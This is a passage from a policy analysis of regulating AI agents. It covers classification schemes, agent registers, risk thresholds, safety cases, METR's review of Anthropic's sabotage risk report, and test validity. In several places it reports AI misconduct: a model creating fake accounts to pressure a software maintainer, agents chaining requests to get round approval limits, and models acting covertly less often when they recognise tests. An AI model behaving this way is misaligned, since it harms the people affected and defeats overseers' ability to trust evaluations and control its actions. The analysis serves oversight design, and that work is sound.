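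This is a reasonable way to single out systems that could replace people across many jobs, but it is a poor guide to an agent's effects on its surroundings. The Go program AlphaGo chose its own moves and played better than any human. A regulator could rate it strong in both autonomy and intelligence and put it in RT-2, though it could affect nothing outside the game. A mediocre agent with access to a hospital's drug pumps might be strong in autonomy alone and fall into RT-1.

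Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, avoid this by giving a system the highest tier that any of their measures indicates. One measure is the seriousness of the field it works in, which would catch the hospital agent. Another is autonomy, which rises from answering prompts to using tools with human confirmation, carrying out plans with human checkpoints, acting for long periods with delegated authority, and finally acquiring resources or creating other agents. The drawback is that one high score can impose strict controls on an otherwise harmless system.

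### Classifying agents by what kind of entity they are

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, argue that the law should first decide what kind of entity a robot or agent is. They score it as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking. They then use the pattern of scores to place it in one of three classes.

- **Confined actors**, such as factory robots and diagnostic software, have minimal social ties. Stricter product liability and safety certification would govern them.
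- **Socially-aware interactors**, such as companion robots and AI tutors, have at least moderate social ties. Their makers and deployers would owe duties of care to the people who come to depend on them.
- **Integrated agents** would score deep on all four dimensions and pursue long-term goals. They would have a limited legal personality, comparable to a company's.

The scheme covers a harm that the other schemes mostly don't cover, which can arise when a user's relationship with a system changes. For example, a cleaning robot may become an elderly person's main companion without any change to its software or permissions. Ning and Ding would reassess systems after major updates, after an initial period of perhaps 12 months, or when users report that their relationship with the system has changed.

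Ning and Ding's classification is much less useful for agents that act without forming relationships. A system with deep scores for computing and thinking can still be classed as a confined actor, and Ning and Ding accept that automated trading may need different measures. They have not yet validated their combined scores, and they expect some manufacturers to hide social features to stay in a lower class. Robots in the middle class would also get some protection against "arbitrary deactivation", to spare the people attached to them. This protection could make it harder to stop a dangerous machine, so lawmakers would have to exempt safety shutdowns.

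### The loan agent with three sets of permissions

The bank can use the same model in its loan agent in at least three ways. Applying the scales of Feng and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gives roughly this result:

| | Advises | Decides with approval | Decides and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads the file and makes a recommendation; cannot contact applicants | Asks applicants for documents, decides, and prepares payments for a clerk to release | Does the same but sends up to 20,000 euros itself |
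| Role of bank staff | Operator (level 1) | Approver (level 4) | Observer (level 5), if staff can only watch or switch it off |
| Autonomy | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 or E.4, by analogy |
| Duties that could follow | Periodic review of its recommendations | A level 4 certificate; tests of whether it asks for approval when it should | A level 5 certificate; continuous monitoring, a means of override and limits on payments |

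Aguirre's tiers are harder to apply. If the agent assesses loans as well as an expert but can do nothing else, it is strong only in intelligence when it advises, and falls into RT-1. Giving it the power to decide on loans and pay them out makes it strong in autonomy too and moves it to RT-2. But if the regulator counts the generality of the underlying model, the same change moves it from RT-2 to RT-3, which requires approval before training. A law would have to specify whether the tiers apply to the model or to the bank's agent.

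All three versions stay in the AI Act's high-risk tier. Once that tier's duties take effect, the bank will have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and explain to applicants what part it played in a decision. Those duties should not depend on the agent's permissions, since an unfair recommendation can cost someone a loan even if a clerk makes the final decision. Park's *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* similarly separates duties by type of task, with fairness and explainability for "allocative" AI, which seems to include lending, and safety for "autonomous" AI. Under that approach, letting the agent make payments would add safety duties without removing the fairness duties.

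The middle column also shows why it matters which actions need approval. A clerk who only releases payments would never see the self-employed applicants who gave up when asked for payslips. To catch this, the bank would have to review document requests and withdrawn applications as well as payments.

### Registering agents

Duties are of little use if nobody knows whose agent caused the harm. Suppose a borrower's AI agent applies to ten banks and gives them a false income. The banks know they were dealing with software, but may not know whom to sue. In 2025, agents such as OpenAI's Operator needed users to enter a name and card details for each purchase. An agent that works alone for days may leave no such record.

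In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a public register of AI agents, like the one for companies. A company must give the state a name and address for legal papers, so someone with a claim against it does not have to track down its shareholders. An AI agent's entry would identify a person or business that answers for it. Lawmakers would decide separately whether to hold the user or the developer liable.

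The people and companies that deal with agents would do most of the enforcement. The law would require them to check an agent's registration, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work in the country. If an agent broke the rules, the state could revoke its registration, and nobody could then lawfully do business with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". In the example, a complaint from one bank could lead the state to revoke the agent's registration, which would stop it from borrowing anywhere else.

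The register could also support the classification schemes by listing each agent's certified level and the limits on what it may sign or spend. A bank's computers could check these before accepting an agent's application. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually need to let agents own property and be sued in their own name. Agents would then need assets or insurance to meet claims, which would partly answer the objection that an agent has no money to pay a fine.

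Revoking an agent's registration works only if the agent needs someone's cooperation. An agent that breaks into a network with a stolen password has no customer or supplier to check its registration. Claude Mythos 5, which created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, could presumably have left its registration off those accounts. The register is therefore better suited to regulating commerce than hacking, and even in commerce it requires a reliable way to tell that a customer is an agent and that its credentials are not copied.

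### Permissions that change

A company can give an agent a new tool in minutes, far faster than an official can reclassify the agent. Under the proposal by Feng and colleagues, a change in tools or environment can invalidate an agent's certificate, though renewal could be quick for a minor update. A business that adjusts its agents every day would still either spend much of its time renewing certificates or stop reporting small changes.

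Regulators could reduce this burden by approving an upper limit instead of an exact configuration. They might let the bank use any tools it likes, as long as the agent cannot pay more than 20,000 euros per loan or 1 million euros a day. The bank would need a new assessment only if it wanted to raise those limits. Utah already loosens the supervision of an AI that writes prescriptions in stages, and California restricts where some driverless cars may go.

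But the written permissions may differ from what an agent can do, as the setup error in the Zero Energy hacking test showed. An inspector would have to test the limits as well as read them. The limits should also be built into the payment system, where the agent cannot change them, and not only written in its instructions.

### Deployers and chains of agents

The company that develops an agent often does not choose its permissions, so a rule aimed only at the developer would miss the IT department that connects the invoice assistant to a bank account. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act has a weakness here. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and may specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, but the Act does not clearly require the deployer to put complex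 oversight measures in place.

The natural solution is to make whoever grants a permission responsible for it. This suits a bank, which has security staff and a regulator. The owner of a small shop who clicks "allow" on a list of permissions may not know what they have agreed to, so the developer would also need a duty to set safe defaults. The maker of a tool could also have duties, such as offering spending limits.

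Responsibility is harder to trace when agents use other agents. A loan agent that isn't permitted to make payments could send the payment request to a separate payments agent. Each agent might stay within its own limits, yet together they would decide on a loan and pay it out without a human. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system, so even an agent at the approver level may have no person checking it.

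A rule could prevent this by counting everything an agent can bring about through others as part of its own permissions, and by requiring a named person to approve certain actions. The payments agent would then have to check that a clerk had approved the loan. Registration could help investigators trace the chain afterwards, but only if every agent in it recorded who had asked it to act.

### When approval becomes a formality

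All of these schemes treat human involvement as a safeguard, but its value depends on how much attention people can give. At 60 applications an hour, the loan agent handles 1,440 a day. If three clerks each spend seven hours on approvals, they have 1,260 minutes, or about 53 seconds per application. A careful 20-minute review of each would limit them to 63 a day.

Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" and add that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something dangerous may be almost as risky as one that needs none. A law that imposed much lighter duties on approver-level agents would encourage companies to add an approval step that users routinely accept.

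Mechanisms for stopping a system or undoing its actions also have limits. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown works only if its designers can specify in advance what should trigger it. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none once, for example, money has left the country.

The bank could test its approvals by adding fake applications with forged payslips to the clerks' queue. If the clerks caught only one in five, the regulator could treat the agent almost as if it paid out loans without approval. The bank could then slow the agent down, hire more clerks or send them only the riskiest loans. The last option is the cheapest, but it works only if the agent or another program can recognise which loans are risky.

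## Regulating by the risk of harm

Holding a loan agent's payments for two days, or having clerks approve them, makes serious harm less likely, but a regulator may still want to know how much risk remains. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a rule based on risk needs an estimate of both and a limit to compare the estimate with.

### Sorting uses and estimating risk

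The tiers that earn the AI Act the name "risk-based" sort systems by use and do not measure the risk of any particular one. The bank's agent would stay in the high-risk tier even if it made ten times as many mistakes. Lawmakers judged the danger of credit scoring in general when they drew up Annex III, and nobody has to judge it again for each agent. Sorting is therefore easy and predictable, and a bank can learn its duties before it builds anything, but it gets no lighter duties for building a safer agent.

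An estimate of risk starts with the particular system. An analyst lists the scenarios in which it could do harm, gives each a probability and a severity, and adds up the products:

expected harm = sum over all scenarios of (probability × severity)

Suppose the agent makes 50,000 decisions a year and gets 0.4 per cent of them wrong. Each wrong decision causes 1,500 euros of harm, for example by driving a reliable applicant to a more expensive lender. There is also a 1 per cent chance each year that a failure across all loans, such as a corrupted data feed, causes 20 million euros of harm. The bank considers having clerks check the agent's decisions, which would catch three quarters of the ordinary errors.

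| Expected harm per year | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50,000 × 0.4% × 1,500 = 300,000 euros | 75,000 euros |
| Failure across all loans | 1% × 20,000,000 = 200,000 euros | 200,000 euros |
| Total | 500,000 euros | 275,000 euros |

The check would not catch the rare failure, because the clerks would read the same corrupted data as the agent. Even so, a rule capping expected harm at 300,000 euros would now allow the bank to go ahead.

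The harm would be about 75,000 euros in 99 years out of 100 and more than 20 million in the remaining year, so no actual year would look like that average. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such failure is almost 10 per cent. The bank could compensate the 50 people a year whom the clerks miss, but a failure across all loans might leave thousands of households with debts they cannot repay.

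The estimate for the rare failure is also much less reliable. The agent makes about 200 wrong decisions a year, enough for the bank to measure the rate fairly well, but the bank may never see the rare failure. If the yearly chance of that failure were 1 per cent, the bank would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. If it were 5 per cent, the bank would still have a 60 per cent chance, but the expected harm with the check in place would be 1,075,000 euros instead of 275,000.

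The total expected harm also does not show who suffers. If all 50 remaining errors fell on self-employed applicants, the total would be the same, but those applicants would have good reason to complain of unfair treatment.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold can deal with rare disasters by setting separate limits for different sizes of harm. A regulator might allow up to 100,000 euros a year of expected harm from ordinary errors, and at most a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a failure costing more than 10 million euros. With the clerks' check, the loan agent would meet the first limit but exceed the second tenfold. The bank would then have to address the failure itself, for example by capping daily payments or comparing the data feed with a second source.

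Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for such limits on advanced AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They found that AI companies defined the limits for releasing a model by what the model could do and did not seem to use risk thresholds, although other industries do. They write that a company can either estimate a system's risk and compare it directly with a risk threshold, or use the risk threshold to work out a capability threshold and test the system against that.

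Under the indirect method, if the regulator accepts 100,000 euros of ordinary harm a year from the loan agent, and each of its 50,000 decisions could do 1,500 euros of harm, the highest acceptable error rate is 100,000 ÷ (50,000 × 1,500), or about 0.13 per cent. The bank can measure an error rate, and it does not need to repeat the whole risk estimate each time it updates the agent.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on the indirect method until estimates of AI risk become more reliable. They think regulators should eventually set the thresholds, because a company that sets its own threshold decides how much danger other people must accept.

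### Deriving a hacking limit from expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to apply the indirect method to the most advanced models. AI companies set different capability thresholds for themselves, so a company with strict rules may feel pressure to match a competitor's weaker ones. The paper therefore looks for a minimum that every company would share and an auditor could check.

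For hacking, the calculation starts with the harm that cybercrime does without AI. Anterola and colleagues use Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to attacks on a whole country's systems, and give each type a number of attempts, a chance of success and an average loss. For example, ransomware attacks on large companies account for 100 billion dollars a year, based on 50,000 attempts, a 50 per cent chance of success and an average loss of 4 million dollars per successful attack.

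Next they estimate what a capable model would add if anyone could use it through its developer's servers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's older simulated network, in six of ten attempts, so the paper gives AI-assisted attacks on large companies a 60 per cent chance of success. It assumes that AI would also add 10 per cent to the number of attempts:

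5,000 extra attempts × 60% × 4 million dollars = 12 billion dollars a year

The ten types of attack together come to 67.9 billion dollars. The paper then adjusts this total for who can use the model:

| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year | Range if the baseline is 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 135.8 billion dollars | 27.2 to 271.6 billion |
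| Anyone, through the developer's servers | 67.9 billion | 13.6 to 135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | 39.3 billion | 7.9 to 78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.32 billion | 0.06 to 0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff only | less than 0.01 billion | – |

The paper takes its limit of 1 billion dollars of damage from state laws in California and New York. To meet it, a developer's safeguards would have to cut the harm to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 67.9) of what open access would cause. An auditor could in principle check this by measuring how often criminals pass the identity checks, get round the filters or take over a customer's account.

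The paper also proposes a capability limit. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones within a fixed computing budget. In April 2026 the limit would have covered Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also met OpenAI's own hacking threshold, but Anthropic had no such threshold.

### Problems with the hacking figures

Anterola and colleagues set out to derive thresholds from expected harm, but their hacking limit does not come from that calculation. They state that the limit would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it marks the point at which models went from never completing the network to sometimes doing so. By their arithmetic, even a model that never completed it would add 49.9 billion dollars of harm, mostly through phishing and simple fraud. A limit based on the 1-billion-dollar figure would have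 to cover much weaker models.

The rule for deciding when a model has crossed the line also fails to guard against a single lucky run, as it is meant to. It uses a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that would fit the test results, and a model crosses the line when the lower end of that range is above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson method that the paper specifies, the lower end rises above zero as soon as a model succeeds once.

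Several of the inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge:

- They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the total would come to 500 billion dollars. The large share from phishing and fraud is therefore an assumption, not a finding.
- The adjustments for who can use the model have no published source. The low figure for vetted customers depends entirely on them.
- Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack on a large company gives 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of the 60 per cent in the main estimate. With the lower figure, the 12 billion dollars for ransomware would fall to about 1.7 billion.
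- The estimate ignores AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the extra phishing, fraud and other common attacks, the total would fall to 30.7 billion dollars.
- California's 1 billion dollars refers to a single incident, whereas the paper adds up a year of attacks around the world, most of them small.

The finding about open access is more robust than the others, because the estimated total would have to be almost 70 times too high for the true figure to be below 1 billion dollars. It is much harder to say whether vetting customers is enough, which is what a developer with a dangerous model most needs to know.

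### Where the evidence runs out

For biological weapons, the paper counts casualties instead of dollars and divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI raised the chance of a successful plan from 50 to 100 per cent, and the laboratory work still had a 1 per cent chance of success, the combined chance would rise only from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Current models help most with information, while the hardest stages still depend on materials and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening those barriers.

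They do not put a number on the risk, because there have been too few sophisticated biological attacks to base one on. Analysts can check an estimate of ransomware losses against real losses, but they can only ask experts how likely a hypothetical biological attack is to succeed. No single existing test covers the whole process, has been checked across several companies, and is still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

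Anthropic's trials, which measured how much a model's help improved people's written protocols, come closest. Anthropic set a score of 2 as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be chance. The paper can therefore describe what a biological limit should look like, but nobody could apply it yet. The limit would take effect when experts' estimates, combined in a simulation, showed a large enough increase in the chance of success at the hardest stages.

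For AI that automates AI research, the paper drops expected harm altogether, since nobody has seen such a change before and it could make many different harms worse. It uses the speed of progress instead. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's is twice the normal rate for a year. If "several months" means three, both give the same gain over the usual trend:

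- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress
- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

The paper proposes that everyone use OpenAI's version, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 but well short of five times.

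This limit is easy to check from public data, but the two company rules match only at exactly three months. A company whose models improved at four times the trend for a whole year would gain 36 months of extra progress without ever crossing the proposed limit. The limit may also take effect only after progress has sped up again, because it measures improvement that happens before the new model can help with research.

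### What counts as acceptable under Article 9

The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the remaining risks are "acceptable", but it gives no figure. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the dispute over that word through the drafts of Article 9.

The Commission's original proposal told developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The phrase came from the EU's rules on medical devices, which add that manufacturers need not reduce risks in ways that worsen the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. The Commission left out that qualification. Parliament's draft of June 2023 allowed developers to consider what was reasonable and to weigh costs and benefits.

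The loan agent shows how much depends on the choice. The clerks' check removes 225,000 euros of expected harm a year. Suppose it costs 100,000 euros, and that a second and a third check would cost the same and each catch three quarters of the errors that the previous one missed:

| Check | Cost | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 euros | 225,000 euros |
| Second | 100,000 euros | 56,250 euros |
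| Third | 100,000 euros | about 14,060 euros |

If the bank simply compared costs and benefits, it would stop after the first check. Taken literally, "as far as possible" would require all three checks and then a fourth, since each prevents some harm.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider the literal reading unworkable and give evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard on risk management because it let manufacturers weigh costs. The European version later required manufacturers to reduce risks without any "room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs but in a separate document, so the strict rule made the real decisions harder for regulators to see.

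The case for a stricter rule is that the bank pays for the checks while the applicants suffer the errors. A bank that counts both equally may decide that wronging 50 people a year is cheaper than paying more clerks. Some industries therefore give extra weight to safety, and a company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is far greater than its benefit. If the bank had to count each euro of harm to applicants three times, the second check would be worth 168,750 euros and would be required. The third would be worth about 42,000 euros and would still not be required. But somebody has to choose the weight and decide whether discrimination can fairly be priced at 1,500 euros, or priced at all.

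The enacted Article 9 includes language from both sides. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which suggests the strict reading. But the article covers only risks that they can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A bank could cite "reasonably" to argue against the second check, and a regulator could reply that the check is plainly feasible.

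The article does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most high-risk systems, the developer judges first, because it carries out its own conformity assessment. In practice, standards may largely determine what counts as acceptable. Certifiers of medical devices treat the use of state-of-the-art safety measures as evidence that a manufacturer has done all it can, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect the same for AI. They argue that regulators should provide detailed guidance and that the people affected should have a real say, because the judgements involve values as well as engineering.

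### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The company has to show that it took precautions, as it would to comply with a standard, and also explain why those precautions are sufficient.

The method developed in hazardous industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil. The disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea did much to spread it in Britain. In July 1988, workers on the platform started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. A government inspector had visited the month before without noticing the faults in the system for recording maintenance work. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring each operator to identify the major hazards on its own installation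 and show the regulator how it controlled them. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992.

A safety case for the loan agent might have this structure:

- **Main claim:** the agent is safe enough to handle personal loans for the next 12 months.
  - **Ordinary errors do less than 100,000 euros of harm a year.** The evidence is a review of 5,000 past decisions, and a trial in which clerks caught three quarters of the errors planted in their queue.
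  - **A failure across all loans has less than a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of costing over 10 million euros.** The evidence is a test of the payment cap and an estimate of how quickly staff would notice a corrupted data feed.
  - **Errors do not fall mainly on one group.** The evidence is a comparison of wrongful refusals and abandoned applications among employed and self-employed people.

A reviewer can challenge each part of an argument set out this way. The clerks may have worked harder during the trial than they usually do. The payment cap limits how much money leaves the bank, but it does not help people whom the agent wrongly refuses. And if the 5,000 past decisions came from a year without a recession, they provide little evidence of how the agent would perform in one.

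Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated their task as documenting this. A company that writes a safety case for a model it has already decided to release faces the same temptation. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on the people who try to find fault with it, and they need the freedom and information to do so.

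### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's published risk reports come close to being safety cases for its AI models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that serve aims their developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and its successor on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

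In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has low expected harm.
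3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some situations, and that Anthropic has missed, has low expected harm.
5. If known or situational misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
6. If a model were misaligned everywhere, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
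7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

The claims support one another. For example, the sixth is fairly weak, so the argument depends heavily on the third. Anthropic bases the third on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It also lists weaknesses in its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

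The most detailed outside response came from METR on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low in July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. Of the eight claims, they relied most on the first.

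They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

That last doubt is serious, because a reassuring result from a weak method proves little. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the method never raises a false alarm. A reassuring result lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if the method detects high risk nine times in ten, but only to about 15 per cent if it does so three times in ten.

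Jurkovic and colleagues also based their agreement on limited capability, which will not last. An argument that a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable has to be made again for each more capable model. A regulator that accepted a safety case on these grounds would need to set an expiry date or name the capability level at which approval would lapse.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could judge the argument but not investigate the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes to wording, clarity and method after its comments.

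METR had much more access when it examined the part of the report about automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company and its reviewer can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether a threshold has been met. If a law attached duties to the threshold, what the company had to do would depend on how that disagreement was resolved.

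Greater access also made the evidence harder to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

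Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic obstacle. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Until both change, an outside reviewer can find gaps in a company's reasoning but will often have to rely on judgement about how much those gaps matter. The bank, by contrast, can count its loan agent's wrong decisions and compare the total with what its safety case predicted.

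## Testing whether a system meets such criteria

A bank can't directly count all of its AI loan agent's wrong decisions, because it will eventually learn whether the people it lent to repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. Experts could review a sample of refusals, or the bank could lend to a few refused applicants and see whether they repay. The two methods may give different error rates for the same agent, so if a legal duty depends on that rate, somebody has to choose which method to use.

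### What a test must provide

A test needs to be valid, meaning that it measures what the law requires. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask auditors to protect both construct validity, which means that the test measures the right quality, and ecological validity, which means that its conditions resemble real use. A test of the loan agent on complete, neatly scanned applications might measure its judgement well but reveal little about how it treats customers who photograph their payslips in bad light.

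A second tester who follows the same method should get a similar result. Models can respond differently to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. The tester also has to record the model's version, instructions, tools and budget. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

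The law also needs a pass mark and a sample large enough to apply it. Suppose the loan agent may get at most 0.5 per cent of its decisions wrong. A reviewer checks a random sample and passes the agent if the sample's error rate is 0.5 per cent or lower.

| Agent's true error rate | Chance of passing with 1,000 decisions | Chance of passing with 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (lawful) | 79% | 95% |
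| 0.8% (unlawful) | 19% | less than 0.1% |

With the smaller sample, about one lawful agent in five fails and about one unlawful agent in five passes. A bank that controlled the tester could repeat the small test and report only the best result. In three attempts, an unlawful agent would have a 47 per cent chance of passing at least once. The tester therefore has to be someone the bank does not control, and has to choose the sample and report every attempt.

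### Volkswagen's emissions test

A firm can defeat a performance rule by cheating on the test, as Volkswagen did in the United States. Diesel cars there could emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and manufacturers could choose how to meet the limit. Laboratories checked compliance by running each model on rollers through a fixed driving cycle. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the cycle and run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the limit.

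Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The test had a clear pass mark, and its fixed procedure gave the same result in every laboratory. But that procedure also made the test easy to recognise, which destroyed its validity. AI testers face the same conflict between repeatability and validity. If they publish their questions, others can repeat the test, but developers can also train their models on them.

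In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examine the case and describe a precedent. In 1998, the US government reached settlements with seven makers of truck engines that also used software to meet the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the highway. Coglianese and Nash warn that a firm free to choose how it complies can also choose ways to pass the test without achieving its purpose. They conclude that regulators who use such rules have to stay vigilant instead of relying on a passing result.

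In 2017, the EU responded by adding measurements on the road. A banking regulator could similarly sample the loan agent's real decisions each month without warning the bank.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their cheating software deliberately, so heavy fines can deter others from doing the same. But a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, and a fine for cheating would not deter that. Holding the company responsible for how its system behaves in use would still give it a reason to look for such differences.

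### Weak prompts and small budgets

In testing, elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Scores can depend heavily on it. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and added plausible but wrong advice to the request. The pass rate fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent, and a warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

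The researchers were studying how agents handle bad advice, and no competent tester would include such advice in a capability test. Even so, if a law set a threshold at 50 per cent, a few sentences in the request would determine whether the same model fell above or below it.

A test's time limit can also affect its result. In the AI Security Institute's December hacking test, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than 42 hours, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded those runs as failures.

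A developer gains from a half-hearted test when a high score would bring extra duties, as with a test of hacking ability. If a high score would instead earn permission to sell, as with a loan agent's accuracy, the developer gains from an easy test. A law can reduce the problem of half-hearted testing by fixing a minimum budget and requiring the tester to report how it tried to get the best performance from the model. A failed attempt would then show only that the model could not do the task within that budget.

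### Models that recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one test and one real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure for people was 92 per cent, but models have improved greatly since then.

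A system can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding information that its user needed. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across 26 tests. But the researchers found that models acted covertly less often when they identified a situation as a test, and could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

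A simple calculation shows how this can mislead a regulator. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test:

- If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 20% × 5% = 1 per cent.
- If its successor recognises 98 per cent, the measured rate is 2% × 5% = 0.1 per cent.

The successor looks ten times safer but behaves just as badly in use. Newer Anthropic models did better in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, but that also may not mean they behave better in use.

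Developers have started to examine whether models recognise when they are being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A law could require every tester to publish how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and treat a good result as inconclusive if that figure was high. The missing evidence would then have to come from records of real use.

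When a model demonstrates a harmful ability in a test, it is much less of a problem if the model recognized that it was being tested. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the network was real.

### From a model to a working system

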